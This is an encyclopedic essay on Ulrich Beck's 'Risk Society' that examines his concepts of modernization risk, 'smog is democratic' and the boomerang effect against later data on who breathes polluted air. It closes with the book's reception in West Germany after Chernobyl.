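# Ulrich Beck's "Risikogesellschaft" (1986) and its reception after Chernobyl

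## From distributing wealth to distributing invisible risks

In *Risikogesellschaft* (1986, in English *Risk Society*), the West German sociologist Ulrich Beck argues that rich industrial countries are moving from conflicts over who gets the wealth towards conflicts over who bears the hazards of producing it, such as radioactivity, pesticide residues and polluted air. He calls a society in which those hazards dominate a "risk society". Beck wrote the book before the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986, and it reached readers in the aftermath.

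Beck (1944–2015) had worked in Munich on the sociology of labor and the professions, and was professor of sociology at Bamberg from 1981 to 1992 (Rasborg, *Ulrich Beck*, 2021). In the introduction to *Politik in der Risikogesellschaft* (1991), he recalled that he was already using the term "risk society" in 1984.

The book has three themes: risk, individualization and reflexive modernization. Individualization means that people lose the ready-made paths of class, family and gender roles and have to put a life together for themselves. Reflexive modernization is Beck's term for the stage at which modern society has to deal with problems caused by its own success. *Buchbesprechung* (1987) describes the middle part, on individualization, as the longest and the richest in evidence. In *Demokratisierung des Risikos?* (2010), the historian Metzler considers the parts only loosely connected and suspects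 that the book owes its enormous popularity mainly to the part on risk.

### Why conflicts over hazards join conflicts over wealth

In *Risk Society*, the English edition of the book, Beck (1992) starts from hunger. While a society is poor, people fight over wealth and put up with a good deal of smoke and poison because industry promises to feed them. In Western welfare states, higher productivity, legal protections and welfare provision have reduced obvious material need so far that many people worry about being overweight instead. The same growth in productive power has also created hazards on a scale that earlier generations never met. People therefore have less reason to accept industry's side effects just as those side effects multiply, and conflicts over who causes the hazards and who has to live with them join the older conflicts over income and property.

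Beck is more careful here than his reputation suggests. He writes that the two kinds of conflict "overlap", dates the start of the transition in West Germany to the early 1970s at the latest, and adds, "We do not yet live in a risk society". Evidence that West Germans still fought over wages in 1986 therefore does not refute his claim, though his slogans about smog affecting everyone alike rather invite that objection.

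It is harder to say what evidence would count against Beck's thesis. In his preface he says that the book does not proceed like empirical social research and offers theory "without any methodological safeguards". To show that awareness of hazards is growing, he points to international surveys and the amount of news coverage but gives no figures from either. The sociologist Hartmut Esser, whose 1987 review Metzler quotes, thought the book described the world of people who can write about the world's troubles beside a glittering lake (Beck says in the preface that he had worked above the Starnberger See) and missed the larger number who deal with everyday shortages. Esser was mainly criticizing the chapters on individualization, but his point also applies to the premise that need had receded.

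Beck's dating of the shift to the 1970s "at the latest" can also be disputed. Culver, Egner and colleagues point out in *Revisiting Risk Society* (2011) that many people already feared during the Cuban missile crisis that civilization could end at any moment. Beck's wording allows an earlier start, but then the shift has little to do with the 1970s in particular.

The role of side effects does seem new in his account. A latent side effect is a harm that nobody intended and that the public does not yet recognize. Beck argues that this label lets production continue in good faith, because nobody saw the harm and so nobody could have prevented it. He parodies the legal maxim that doubt should favor the accused as "in dubio pro progress". The excuse stops working once critics and scientists expose the harm. Managers, researchers and officials then spend more and more of their effort dealing with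 the results of their own earlier work, which is what "reflexive" refers to. Modernization dissolved feudal society in the nineteenth century, and Beck thinks its success is now dissolving industrial society.

### What counts as a modernization risk

Beck acknowledges that people have always run risks. But Columbus's were personal, and the word "risk" then suggested bravery, whereas nuclear fission and stored radioactive waste endanger everyone. In medieval towns, and long afterwards, people could smell the danger. Beck retells the story that sailors who fell into the Thames in the early nineteenth century choked on the fumes before they could drown. Today's pollutants are mostly imperceptible, and they result from too much production rather than too little sanitation. They also spread far from their source. Norway and Sweden had hardly any heavily polluting industry of their own but were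 losing forests to other countries' emissions.

A modernization risk is a hazard that industrial production creates as a side effect. The contrasts Beck uses to reach this idea are weaker than they look. Uwe Lübken, one of the historians among Culver and colleagues, traces the insurance industry back to a fourteenth-century contract between Genoese sea traders, so merchants were pricing and sharing danger at sea long before Columbus sailed. Lübken also notes that natural disasters play no part in Beck's book, although building on floodplains has done much to make floods so destructive. By Beck's own test, the flooding of a housing estate built on a floodplain should count, at least in part, as a modernization risk.

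Insurance is central to the theory. Beck told Culver and colleagues that it was "the key answer" to the uncertainties that modernization produces. In his example, people in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries blamed injured factory workers for their own accidents; insurance gave societies a technical way to handle such conflicts. Beck argues that insurance cannot handle nuclear hazards, because the effects of a reactor accident outlast generations and reach people born years later and far away, so the usual calculation of risk no longer works. He adds that nuclear plants "are not privately insured or insurable". This passage is not in the German text of 1986; Beck added it for the English edition.

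The claim is wrong if taken literally, because operators of nuclear plants did buy private insurance, though only up to a limit. The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 was the model for most countries with privately owned reactors. *Economic Management of Future Nuclear Accidents* explains that the act's central rule is that victims can claim only against the plant's operator. Without that rule, large suppliers would have refused to deliver, since a faulty part could have bankrupted them. Legislators in most countries then capped the operator's liability as well, at a small fraction of the tens of billions of dollars a very serious accident could cost. The state or the victims bear any loss above the cap.

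Beck infers from the cap on nuclear liability that nobody can calculate the hazard, but the cap may show only that the possible loss exceeds insurers' capital. One proposed remedy, the catastrophe bond, would spread the loss over the much larger capital market, though it assumes that investors could put a price on a reactor accident. The history of nuclear liability therefore supports Beck's claim that the industry does not carry its full hazard, but it gives much less support to his claim that the hazard cannot be calculated.

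### How anyone comes to know of a hazard

Beck distinguishes class position, a person's place in the distribution of wealth, from risk position, a person's place in the distribution of hazards. People feel their class position directly but have to learn about their risk position. In his example, someone who loses a job knows it at once, while someone whose tea contains the insecticide DDT does not.

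The tea drinker learns of the risk in several steps. Nobody can taste a trace of DDT or feel radiation, a failure of the senses that Beck returned to in a 1987 essay. Somebody therefore has to supply instruments and a theory of what to look for, which Beck calls the "sensory organs" of science. These yield a concentration. To turn this number into a modernization risk, somebody has to add a cause by tracing the residue back to the way industry or agriculture works. Beck notes that, as we have known at least since Hume, people infer causes rather than perceive them. Somebody also has to set a norm for how much is too much, which depends on how people wish to live, a question that instruments cannot answer.

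Scientists can measure a contaminant without being able to trace its source. In 1985 West Germany's Council of Experts on Environmental Issues reported that mothers' milk often contained significant concentrations of DDT and two related substances. Manufacturers had by then taken these pesticides off the market, and the council could not determine where the residues came from. Beck nonetheless describes a woman in a housing estate outside Munich, nursing her three-month-old son Martin, as "directly related" to the chemical industry, to the farmers who use its products and to the European farm rules that push those farmers into mass production. This is plausible, but it is an interpretation, and Beck admits that with enough ingenuity one can relate everything to everything else in this way.

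Legal systems choose how strictly causation must be proven. When many firms pollute the air and an illness has several possible causes, a victim can almost never prove that one particular firm did the damage. German law nonetheless required something close to such proof. Beck reports that Japanese judges had come to accept a statistical correlation between pollution levels and certain diseases, and had ordered firms to pay very large sums. Much the same evidence could therefore establish a risk in law in Japan but not in Germany.

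The council also stated in its report that the population's exposure to lead was "not dangerous on average". Beck answers with a joke about two men and two apples. One man eats both, so on average they have eaten one each. Similarly, average exposure may be harmless while some people take in a dangerous dose, and the average alone doesn't show this. The joke is a little unfair to the council, which wrote in its next sentence that children living near industrial emitters sometimes had dangerous concentrations of lead. Beck's criticism does hold in one respect, because the council had sorted people by place and age but not by income, work or diet.

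### Needing experts and overruling them

Beck draws two seemingly conflicting conclusions from this. The first is that victims depend on experts. The tea drinker cannot find out whether her tea contains DDT, how much it contains, or whether that amount is harmful, and so loses what Beck calls "cognitive sovereignty" over a matter that concerns her own body. Until scientists recognize a risk, he writes, it does not exist for law, medicine or technology, and nobody prevents it or pays compensation.

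Beck also concludes that scientists have lost their monopoly on saying what is dangerous. His best example is limit values. TCDD, the dioxin that escaped at Seveso in Italy, causes cancer in two animal species. Guinea pigs are ten to twenty times more sensitive to it than mice, and three to five thousand times more sensitive than hamsters. Regulators can't calculate a tolerable dose for humans from these figures, let alone one that suits both infants and adults, so they apply a safety factor and wait to see what happens. They also set a separate limit for each substance, although people are exposed to all of them together. Beck compares this to a gang of poisoners who stand over their victim and plead that each of them stayed under the limit.

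In reactor safety studies, engineers estimate how likely an accident is, while opponents of nuclear power look at how much a single accident could destroy. The two groups disagree about what a society should be prepared to accept, not because either has miscalculated. Engineers have no special authority to decide what is acceptable.

The parents of children with pseudo-croup, which causes fits of coughing and choking, fit both conclusions. They had formed more than a hundred citizens' groups across West Germany. At first their only evidence was their children's symptoms, and experts called the connection with air pollution unproven. So the parents collected data. They learned that investigations had found the illness surprisingly often at short-term levels of 200 micrograms of sulfur dioxide per cubic meter of air, and that the German limit was twice that level and four times what the World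 Health Organization considered acceptable. They also showed that readings stayed within the limit because the authorities averaged those from polluted districts with those from leafy suburbs, and they objected that the average value was not what made their children sick.

As in the example of the apples, but this time with real measurements, the parents challenged the experts using the experts' own tools. Beck's two conclusions are therefore compatible: critics need science to see what they are fighting, but science alone cannot settle what they should put up with. He says less about knowledge that laypeople hold without any help from science, which the British sociologist Brian Wynne would later emphasize. Beck's claim that "There is no expert on risk" goes too far, because there are experts on what dioxin does to guinea pigs, though none on how much dioxin other people ought to accept.

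### Are the risks real?

Beck writes that the latency phase of these hazards is coming to an end, and lists damage that anyone could by then see: forests turned to skeletons, foam on rivers and seas, animals smeared with oil, and pollution eating away at buildings and monuments. This qualifies his argument less than it might appear to, because someone still has to explain what caused the damage. People can see a bare spruce without seeing that acid rain is the cause. Beck notes that as long as they blamed bark beetles, squirrels or the local forestry office, they took the damage for bad forestry.

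In the same passage, Beck asks whether the risks have grown or only our view of them. He calls the matter unclear, then rejects the distinction in the most troublesome sentence in the theory, which says that because risks are risks in knowledge, risks and perceptions of risk are "not different things, but one and the same". Ten pages earlier he had written that material need suppresses people's perception of risks, "but only the perception, not their reality or their effects", and that risks grow especially well when people deny them. As written, the two statements contradict each other, because if a risk is the same thing as the perception of it, a risk that nobody perceives cannot grow.

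(Beck also calls risks "both real and unreal", but that is a harmless point about time. Nitrate from fertilizer had barely reached the deep groundwater when the Council of Experts looked, and might reach it years or decades later. The damage lies in the future, and people act on it now.)

Using two terms where Beck mostly uses one would resolve the contradiction. The DDT in the tea is a hazard, which harms the drinker or doesn't, whatever anybody believes. The public claim that this DDT is an intolerable result of industrial farming is a risk. That claim needs a measurement, a cause and a norm, and it exists only where people make it. Hazards can then grow unseen while risks exist in knowledge. But Beck does not keep to this distinction. In another passage that he added for the English edition, he defines risk as "a systematic way of dealing with hazards and insecurities", and on the next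 page he writes that by risks he means above all radioactivity, which is a hazard rather than a way of dealing with one.

Metzler observes that Beck hardly discusses whether risks are objective facts or social constructions, and suspects that this indecision helped the book to succeed. The indecision is partly excusable in a sociologist, because once people believe in a risk, markets collapse and lawsuits begin, whether or not the science was sound. Beck is right that these effects deserve study in themselves. But he must also hold that some risks are objective facts, because his anger at scientists who deny a danger makes sense only if the danger exists.

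Metzler also faults Beck for not separating risk from danger, and names a sociologist who did, Niklas Luhmann, in *Risiko und Gefahr* (1989). For Luhmann, a possible harm is a risk for those who attribute it to their own decision and a danger for those who attribute it to something outside them. A firm that sells a pesticide runs a risk, while the mother in Munich faces a danger from the same chemical. The distinction would have suited Beck, who describes pollutants as "stowaways of normal consumption" that leave the consumer hardly anything to decide, but uses "risk" for both the firm's position and the mother's.

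Beck later accepted part of the criticism. In an interview with Sørensen in *Risikosamfundet*, fifteen years after the book, he said that he had written it without taking in the specialist literature on risk. He then learned that specialists use the word for uncertainty that can be calculated, whereas he had meant uncertainty that cannot. He added that "danger society" would not have worked as a name either, and Sørensen agreed that it did not sound good.

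The corrected concept fits the passage on nuclear insurance, but it fits much of the rest of the book badly. Researchers could measure sulfur dioxide and relate it to illness, and Beck cites the level above which death rates rise significantly, 300 micrograms per cubic meter. The risk from lead near a smelter can be calculated too. If modernization risks are by definition incalculable, the theory excludes these cases and covers only the reactor catastrophe and perhaps the mixture of many small doses whose joint effect nobody had tested.

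## "Smog is democratic" and the boomerang effect

Beck's best-known sentence is "Not ist hierarchisch, Smog ist demokratisch". The English edition translates it as "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic", which is slightly narrower because *Not* means need or hardship of any kind. In *Risk, class, crisis, hazards and cosmopolitan solidarity/risk community*, Beck (2013) himself gave the first half as "Hunger is hierarchical" and called the sentence a metaphor.

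The line "smog is democratic" suited headlines. Metzler lists a review in the *Frankfurter Rundschau* of October 1986 whose title means, roughly, "Hierarchical need, democratic smog". But the line is misleading without the page before it, where Beck says almost the opposite: "wealth accumulates at the top, risks at the bottom". Unskilled workers are more likely to lose their jobs, people in certain occupations are exposed to most of the radiation and toxic chemicals, and cheap housing stands near the factories. People who fear for their income also put up with more risk. The rich can buy a good deal of safety, such as a second house or eggs from contented hens.

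Beck thinks this pattern held for a long time and still holds for some central kinds of risk. He even expects well-informed shoppers with money to strengthen the old inequalities. But he says none of this is central to how risks spread. The slogan is therefore mostly a claim about a trend, and the example of a poor family living beside a refinery in 1986 is not enough to refute it.

### Three claims in one slogan

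Readers have conflated three of Beck's claims: that modern hazards reach everyone, that exposure to them becomes more equal, and that the harm returns to those who cause it.

Beck argues that hazards reach everyone because pollutants travel. Food chains connect practically everybody on earth, and acid in the air crosses borders, so that lakes were turning acidic even in Canada. He writes that the survival of a blade of grass in the Bavarian Forest ends up depending on international agreements. But pollutants could reach everyone in this way while some people took in a hundred times as much as others.

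To support his claim that risks have an equalizing effect, Beck also argues that it is becoming harder for individuals to protect themselves. A careful shopper can still avoid some contaminated foods, but people of all social strata drink from the same water pipe and breathe the air. In the end, only "not eating, not drinking and not breathing" would protect anyone. The water pipe is a good example because everyone connected to it gets the same water. Air is a weaker example because it is dirtier beside a main road than in a park, and Beck had just explained that poorer people are more likely to live beside factories.

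Beck's formal statement is also weaker than the slogan. He writes that risks have an equalizing effect "within their scope and among those affected by them". Read strictly, this compares victims only with one another, not with people who escaped harm.

Beck never says whether he means the ratio or the gap between rich and poor people's exposure, and the two measures can give different answers. Suppose that people in a rich district breathe 10 units of some pollutant and people in a poor district 30, and that some years later the figures are 40 and 60. The rich now breathe dirtier air than the poor used to, and the ratio between the districts has fallen from 3 to 1.5, so in relative terms exposure has become more equal. But the gap is still 20 units, and if every unit does the same damage, the poor district has as much extra illness as before.

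Beck therefore infers that risk positions are not class positions. Ownership is a relation between people because what one person owns, another does not, and this creates the identities of "them up there" and "us down here". But a person harmed by a hazard takes nothing from anyone else. The "class" of the affected faces at most a "class" of people who are not affected yet.

The first half of this is right, since a child with asthma deprives no healthy child of anything. But healthy people may well be healthy because the hazard has been put somewhere else. If a town moves its incinerator from the rich district to the poor one, the rich district's gain is the poor district's loss, which looks much like the relation Beck reserves for property.

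### What comes back to the producers

The boomerang effect is Beck's claim that hazards "sooner or later" catch up with those who produce or profit from them. He adds that the hazards need not threaten life, and can also damage money, property and legitimacy.

Farming is his main case. West German farmers used 143 kilograms of artificial fertilizer per hectare in 1951 and 378 in 1983. They applied 25,000 tonnes of agricultural chemicals in 1975 and 35,000 eight years later. Grain yields only doubled over the period, and potato yields rose by 20 percent. Meanwhile soils lost fertility and became more prone to erosion, and useful animals and plants disappeared. The Council of Experts counted 519 of 680 grassland plant species as endangered. (The English edition places these plants in Greenland, presumably because somebody misread *Grünland*, the German for grassland.)

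But the yield figures show diminishing returns, not a boomerang. A farmer would expect diminishing returns from tripling almost any input, and yields were still higher in 1983 than in 1951. The lost fertility is better evidence, but it hurts the farmer, whom Beck describes a few pages earlier as perhaps merely the weakest link in the chain, and nothing in the example comes back to the fertilizer manufacturer.

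Beck argues that pollution takes people's property without touching their legal title, which he calls "ecological expropriation". A dying forest loses its value, land prices fall where a coal or nuclear plant is planned, and a family that discovers toxic waste under its housing estate still owns the house but can't do much with it. He cites an estimate, which he calls debatable, that 7 percent of West German land was already too polluted to farm in good conscience. This is one of the best ideas in the chapter because it explains why property owners, and not only the poor, might turn against industry. He suggests, for example, that spa towns ought to campaign for clean air.

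Yet the power plant's neighbors bear the loss rather than its shareholders, and cheap land near a chimney attracts people who can't afford to live elsewhere. Ecological expropriation can therefore help concentrate risks among the poor, even if it first hurts property owners.

Rich countries do get back the pesticides they sell to poor ones, in the cheaper fruit, cacao beans and tea leaves they import. But Beck shifts from the people who profit from the chemicals to the country that made them, where a tea drinker swallows them whether or not she earned anything from their sale. The doses also differ enormously, and residue in a cup of tea in Munich is hardly the same harm as the poisoning he describes abroad. He quotes a German development worker on Sri Lanka, where people spread DDT with their bare hands until they were "powdered white", and cites a count of 120 pesticide deaths on Trinidad,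 an island of 1.2 million people.

Nuclear war is the limiting case of the boomerang effect, in which perpetrator and victim become identical because the war destroys the aggressor too. But it is not a modernization risk in Beck's sense, because those risks are side effects of producing something else, and dropping a hydrogen bomb is not.

Beck claims that the harm reaches those who profit from it "sooner or later". Without a time limit, no observation could refute this, because a defender can always say the harm is still coming. A fair test would set a limit, perhaps the lifetime of the people who made the money, and check whether the harm that reached them came close to what they gained. An owner who died rich at ninety in a clean suburb would then count against Beck, as would any hazard that damaged only one place and then ended.

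### Bhopal and Villa Parisi

Beck himself cites two such cases, both from the magazine *Der Spiegel*. In December 1984 a toxic cloud escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and settled over 65 square kilometers of crowded housing. By the end of that week 3,000 deaths had been counted, and as many as 200,000 people were injured. Hindus burned their dead twenty-five to a pyre until the wood ran short.

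Villa Parisi was a slum of 15,000 people in the Brazilian industrial town of Cubatão, among a refinery, a steelworks and several chemical plants. Residents had to replace their corrugated iron roofs every year because acid rain ate through them. Most of the children had asthma, bronchitis or other diseases of the nose and throat, along with rashes, and the supermarkets sold gas masks. The authorities' emissions meter broke down after a year and a half, apparently because of the pollution. The government had knowingly accepted such conditions. In 1972 Brazil's planning minister boasted that the country "can still afford to import pollution". The local head of Union Carbide, which also had a plant there, told *Der Spiegel* that people were already ill when they arrived.

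Beck concludes that there is a systematic "attraction" between extreme poverty and extreme risk, and adds that only a naive fool would think the people in charge do not know what they are doing. In his account, poor countries welcome factories because hunger is visible and poison is not. He says managers then issue strict safety rules that they know nobody can follow, and blame the workers when something goes wrong.

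Beck's analysis is good, but it is an analysis of class. He tries to reconcile it with the slogan "smog is democratic" by calling the poverty that hazards cause "contagious for the wealthy", and his evidence is the pesticide in the tea. The gas at Bhopal never reached Connecticut, where Union Carbide had its headquarters. The company did lose reputation and pay compensation, which counts as a boomerang under Beck's wider definition. But if that is enough, the claim is only that disasters harm those who cause them, and even this depends on courts and newspapers rather than on the hazard itself.

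### Who breathes the dirtier air

Since 1986 researchers have become much better at measuring which people breathe which pollutants. Most study PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometers across, which cause more early deaths than any other air pollutant in Europe.

Data on air pollution strongly support the claim that hazards reach everyone. *Global Air Pollution Exposure and Poverty*, which covers 211 countries and territories, puts the number of people living with unsafe levels of PM2.5 at 7.3 billion, more than nine in ten people worldwide, based on the World Health Organization's 2021 threshold. About 80 percent of them live in low- and middle-income countries, which is close to those countries' share of the world population. Smog is democratic by this measure, mostly because the threshold is so low that very few people live in places that meet it.

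In Beck's own country, the amount of pollution people breathe varies with class, though the difference is not large. *Lost in aggregation* (2024) combines data on income, air quality and industrial sites in Germany for one-kilometer grid squares. Low-income neighborhoods had 0.5 micrograms more PM2.5 per cubic meter of air than affluent ones, or 0.22 standard deviations. *Breathing unequal air* (2025), which follows households over time, finds that immigrant minorities in Germany also live with dirtier air than other residents, and that the gap is three times as large in England.

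The European Environment Agency's *GDP-related air pollution exposure inequalities between regions in Europe* (2025) compares the poorest fifth of the European Union's small regions with the richest fifth. In 2007, people in the poorest regions breathed air with 19.5 micrograms of pollution per cubic meter, compared with 15.1 in the richest. By 2022 these figures had fallen to 12.7 and 10.1. The ratio stayed at about 1.3, and the agency concludes that there has been no progress in reducing inequality. But the absolute gap fell from 4.4 to 2.6 micrograms, which is progress if the concern is illness rather than relative exposure. Neither measure fits Beck's prediction that growing pollution would make people more equal, because pollution fell and the poor regions remained worse off by about the same proportion. Almost none of the richest regions were among the most polluted fifth.

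The best evidence on individuals comes from the United States, and it fits Beck's claim better. Colmer, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Income, Wealth, and Environmental Inequality in the United States*, linked tax returns from 1979 to 2016 with census records and satellite estimates of PM2.5 where each person lived. They restricted the sample to people aged 25 to 54 and averaged income over five years to smooth out unusually good and bad years. In 1984 the correlation between income and pollution was approximately zero. In 2016 there was still almost no relationship among white Americans, but better-off Black Americans had come to breathe somewhat cleaner air than poor Black Americans, largely because they had moved. At every level of income, Black Americans breathed dirtier air than white Americans.

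The same researchers also tested whether money buys clean air. They found people who had received a large one-time windfall, most likely from a lottery, and followed them for five years. An average windfall of $90,000 lowered a person's exposure by 0.04 micrograms per cubic meter, less than a tenth of the gap between poor and affluent neighborhoods in Germany. This is surprisingly good support for Beck's view that private escape routes are narrow. It has limits, since $90,000 is a modest sum in the American housing market, and outdoor air near the home says nothing about who works in a foundry or owns an air filter. But it should make one suspicious of studies that compare places. When Colmer and colleagues repeated their national estimate with published neighborhood averages, the effect of income came out almost three times as large. (The European agency warns of an error in the other direction: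 inequalities within a city can be much greater than those between regions.)

In the American data, rich and poor were exposed to smog about as equally in 1984 as at any time since, and exposure has become slightly less equal. This is consistent with a roughly even distribution of smog across incomes, but not with a trend toward equality.

Exposure to air pollution has also become more unequal worldwide, which counts against Beck's claim that smog is democratic. Sager (2023) applied the Gini index, which economists use for incomes, to PM2.5 exposure. The index is 0 if everyone breathes equally polluted air and approaches 1 as the pollution is concentrated on a few people. It rose from 0.32 in 2000 to 0.36 in 2020; a later version of the paper, *Global Air Quality Inequality over 2000-2020*, reports a rise from 0.30 to 0.35. Most of the inequality is between countries rather than within them.

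The poor do not always breathe the worst air, however. In developing countries, as the World Bank's *A Surprising truth* points out, wealthy areas tend to have more outdoor pollution than poor ones, because wealth and traffic are both concentrated in cities. In *Inequality in air pollution-attributable mortality by income level between and within countries*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimate that air pollution kills a larger share of people in rich countries, because their populations are older. The affluent also bear the heavier burden of deaths within most countries, except in several low-income ones, where the rural poor breathe especially bad air. These findings give Beck some support, since wealth does not make people safe. The risk is still unequal, though, because it kills more of the rich in some places and more of the poor in others.

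Clean air is about as hard to confine to one group as dirty air. German cities have created low emission zones, which keep out the most polluting vehicles. In *The distributional effects of low emission zones*, Bos, Drupp and Sager (2025) compared changes in PM2.5 inside and outside the zones and put a money value on the improvement. Lower-income residents gained disproportionately within the zones, but across the whole country the benefits were almost proportional to income. A government can therefore make air quality more equal by reducing pollution, whereas Beck had in mind the equality that comes from shared exposure to it.

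### Curran's objection and Beck's reply

Several sociologists had already objected that class still matters. Mythen (2005), in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, questioned Beck's contrast between an age that distributes goods, such as wealth and healthcare, and one that distributes "bads", such as pollution. Dean Curran (2013), in *Risk society and the distribution of bads* (*British Journal of Sociology*), went further and argued that if Beck is right that hazards are multiplying, class should matter *more*.

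Curran argues that Beck treats every risk as if it were a catastrophe. A large income would not protect anyone from the end of the world. But most hazards vary in how much damage they do and how well anyone can calculate them, so people can pay to be a little further away. Those who can outbid the rest get the safest places, and everyone else takes what is left. In a polluted city, a family that is outbid for a house may lose years of life, rather than just a nice view as it would in a clean one. Pollution therefore makes existing differences in wealth matter more, even if nobody becomes richer or poorer.

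Curran's logic is sound, but it applies only to hazards that people can pay to avoid. The American windfalls suggest that outdoor air pollution is a poor example, since $90,000 bought so little improvement in air quality. Housing on a floodplain or a job with toxic chemicals fits the argument better, because a person with savings can refuse either.

Beck replied in the same issue that Curran had considered risks to individuals and their life chances but overlooked systemic risks, which threaten whole institutions such as banks or states. He called class "too soft a category" for the inequality that systemic risks produce. The working paper of the same year gives his example. When large banks failed, governments took over their risks and passed the cost on to pensioners through austerity, while debtor and lender countries fought over the remainder. Beck thinks a theory of classes within one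 nation can't describe this, though he allows that Curran's approach might be helpful at the national level.

The point about borders is fair, and it agrees with Sager's finding that most inequality in air pollution lies between countries. But Beck concedes more of his original argument in the reply than he defends. He writes that the great risk events, from Chernobyl to the euro crisis, bring a "dramatic radicalization of social inequality" both between nations and within them, whereas in 1986 he had said that risks have an equalizing effect. His example of a banker whose losses fall on a pensioner also fits poorly with the boomerang effect, because the harm falls on someone other than the person who caused it.

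*Risk Mismatches and Inequalities* (Curran, 2021) later took up this point by comparing a group's share of the benefits from a risky activity with its share of the damage. In Canada, mining, oil and gas provided 1.1 percent of jobs, but the share of the country's top 1 percent of earners who worked in the sector rose from 2.5 percent in 1991 to 7.1 percent in 2011. Senior managers in the sector who belonged to that top 1 percent earned $639,084 on average in 2010, compared with $411,622 for their counterparts in finance and insurance. These figures show who gains, but not how much climate damage the same managers will suffer, and Curran concedes that the available data are not yet good enough to sort a population into "risk-classes".

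Of Beck's three claims, the one that hazards reach everyone holds almost entirely. Equalization fails as a general trend, though the flat American figures show that income can matter much less than his critics assume. The boomerang effect holds for some farmers and landowners, and it may yet hold for oil executives, but Beck gave no reason why it must. Universal exposure is not enough to support his inference about class, because people who all breathe bad air can still differ in how much they breathe and in whether they profit from it.

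## Chernobyl and the book's success in West Germany

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, a few weeks after Beck finished his manuscript. Shortly before the book went to press, he added a second preface, "Aus gegebenem Anlaß" (roughly, "prompted by events"), and put it ahead of the original one. By 26 September, Beck was explaining life in a risk society to readers of the weekly *Die Zeit* in *Die Gefahr verändert alles* (Beck, 1986). The *Frankfurter Rundschau* ran one of the first reviews of the book on 21 October.

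Later accounts often get this order wrong. The business magazine brand eins (2001) says Beck wrote the book shortly after the accident. Zielcke (2011), in *Ein strategisch inszenierter Irrtum*, an interview with Beck for the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, says it was in the shops a few weeks before. HSPV NRW's *Risikogesellschaft*, a 2020 essay from a German college for police and public administration, dates publication to April 1986 but also describes the preface about Chernobyl. The first edition cannot have come out before the accident, because Metzler quotes a sentence about Chernobyl from its page 7. In the main text, Beck's example of a reactor accident is the one at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Chernobyl therefore had no influence on the argument, though it may have greatly influenced how people read it.

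### Fallout, milk and two limits

The fallout was imperceptible, and the amount that reached people in West Germany depended largely on rain. Hohenemser and Renn (1988) report in *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk* that, at a given distance from the reactor, places where it rained had 15 to 20 times as much radioactivity as dry ones. The worst places in southern Bavaria received more than 40,000 becquerels of cesium 137 per square meter (one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), while the area near Hamburg received less than 2,000.

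The warnings covered sandpits, meadows, lettuce, leaf spinach and fresh milk. Radioactive iodine in milk peaked at around 100 becquerels per liter on the West German side of Lake Constance, where farmers kept their dairy cattle off the pastures, and at around 1,000 on the Swiss side, where the cows went on grazing.

The federal government's radiation protection commission recommended a limit of 500 becquerels of iodine 131 per liter of milk, while the state of Hesse set a limit of 20. The milk from Lake Constance, at 100 becquerels per liter, would have met the federal limit but was five times the Hessian limit.

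Hohenemser and Renn explain how such conflicts arose across Europe. National authorities set a maximum level, but radiation protection also follows the principle that exposure should be as low as reasonably achievable. Local officials saw that they could achieve lower levels and made those the standard. Each decision was defensible, but people had two limits for the same food and no reliable way to tell what either meant for their health. In southern West Germany, local officials' measurements also contradicted the federal government's assurances of safety. Some Germans complained that the government told them too little, and others that they had more information than they could handle.

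Despite this confusion, opposition to nuclear power generally rose more in countries that received more radiation. Hohenemser and Renn compared the average radiation dose in each country with the change in opposition, using polls from before the accident, just after it and a year later. Opposition rose by 6 percentage points in the United States, which received almost no fallout, by 12 in France and by about 30 in Finland. The correlation between dose and change in opinion was 0.82 just after the accident and still 0.79 a year later, although somewhat more than half of the increase in opposition had disappeared by then.

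Government action also tracked the amount of fallout, though less closely. By the countries' own rough estimates, Austria's precautions averted half of the dose its people would otherwise have received in the first year, West Germany's averted about 30 percent, and France's averted almost none. Countries that relied heavily on nuclear power tended to do less, though the relationship was weak. Hohenemser and Renn suggest that French officials, for instance, may not have wanted to alarm people about France's own reactors. In one survey, 63 percent of French respondents believed that their government was not telling the truth.

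Hohenemser and Renn conclude that the response of publics and governments was surprisingly rational. This is a good answer to anyone who dismissed the reaction as hysteria, but it rests on national averages from about a dozen countries. Places with more fallout presumably also had more frightening news, so the correlation between fallout and response does not show that people were weighing doses. Greece is also a poor fit, since its average dose was half of West Germany's but opposition rose by about 30 points in both countries, perhaps because so many Greeks had had no opinion before. The precautions individuals took seem to have had less to do with contamination than with their trust in the government.

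### "The end of the others"

In the new preface, Beck argues that every earlier catastrophe had left room for "others". War, persecution and poverty struck particular people, and everyone else could withdraw behind "real and symbolic borders". He places Chernobyl last in a series that includes the two world wars, Auschwitz, Nagasaki, Harrisburg (the city near Three Mile Island) and Bhopal. Fallout crossed the borders, and Beck calls this "the end of the others". He writes that people felt at its mercy whatever their social position and could do almost nothing except deny it. Markets collapsed, the law had no category for what had happened, and official reassurance made people afraid. He ends by remarking that his theory could now pass for a flat description of the present.

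Beck took the argument further in *Die Entmündigung der Sinne* (roughly "the disenfranchisement of the senses"), an essay published in a trade union monthly in February 1987. In a thought experiment, he imagines that the weather services had failed, the mass media had kept silent and the experts had not quarreled, and he concludes that no one in West Germany would have noticed anything. The lettuce was as green and crisp as ever, yet it had become worthless, and it hardly mattered whether it was contaminated or people only believed it was.

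Beck compares the loss of private control over the "means of perception" with the old socialist demand to abolish private ownership of the means of production. People had fought over that demand for more than a century, but private control of perception vanished without appearing in any party program. The result was an "anthropological shock". People who thought they ran their own lives discovered that they had only what Beck calls fourth-hand knowledge on a question of survival, and that retreating into private life no longer helped.

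Beck is right in the thought experiment that, without instruments, West Germans would have noticed nothing in 1986. This holds for longer than he claims, because they would not have noticed any later cancer deaths by 2036 either. Hohenemser and Renn give a rough rule of one additional cancer death for every 50 to 100 person-sieverts, a unit that adds up the doses of a whole population. For West Germany, that means 600 to 1,200 deaths over fifty years, or possibly none if very low doses do no harm. Nobody could pick those deaths out of the statistics, because about one person in five dies of cancer anyway.

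The essay is also much better than the book on one point. Beck separates the danger itself, the picture of it that institutions construct, and what people believe in everyday life, and says that all three vary independently. This contradicts his statement in the book that risks and perceptions of risk are the same thing.

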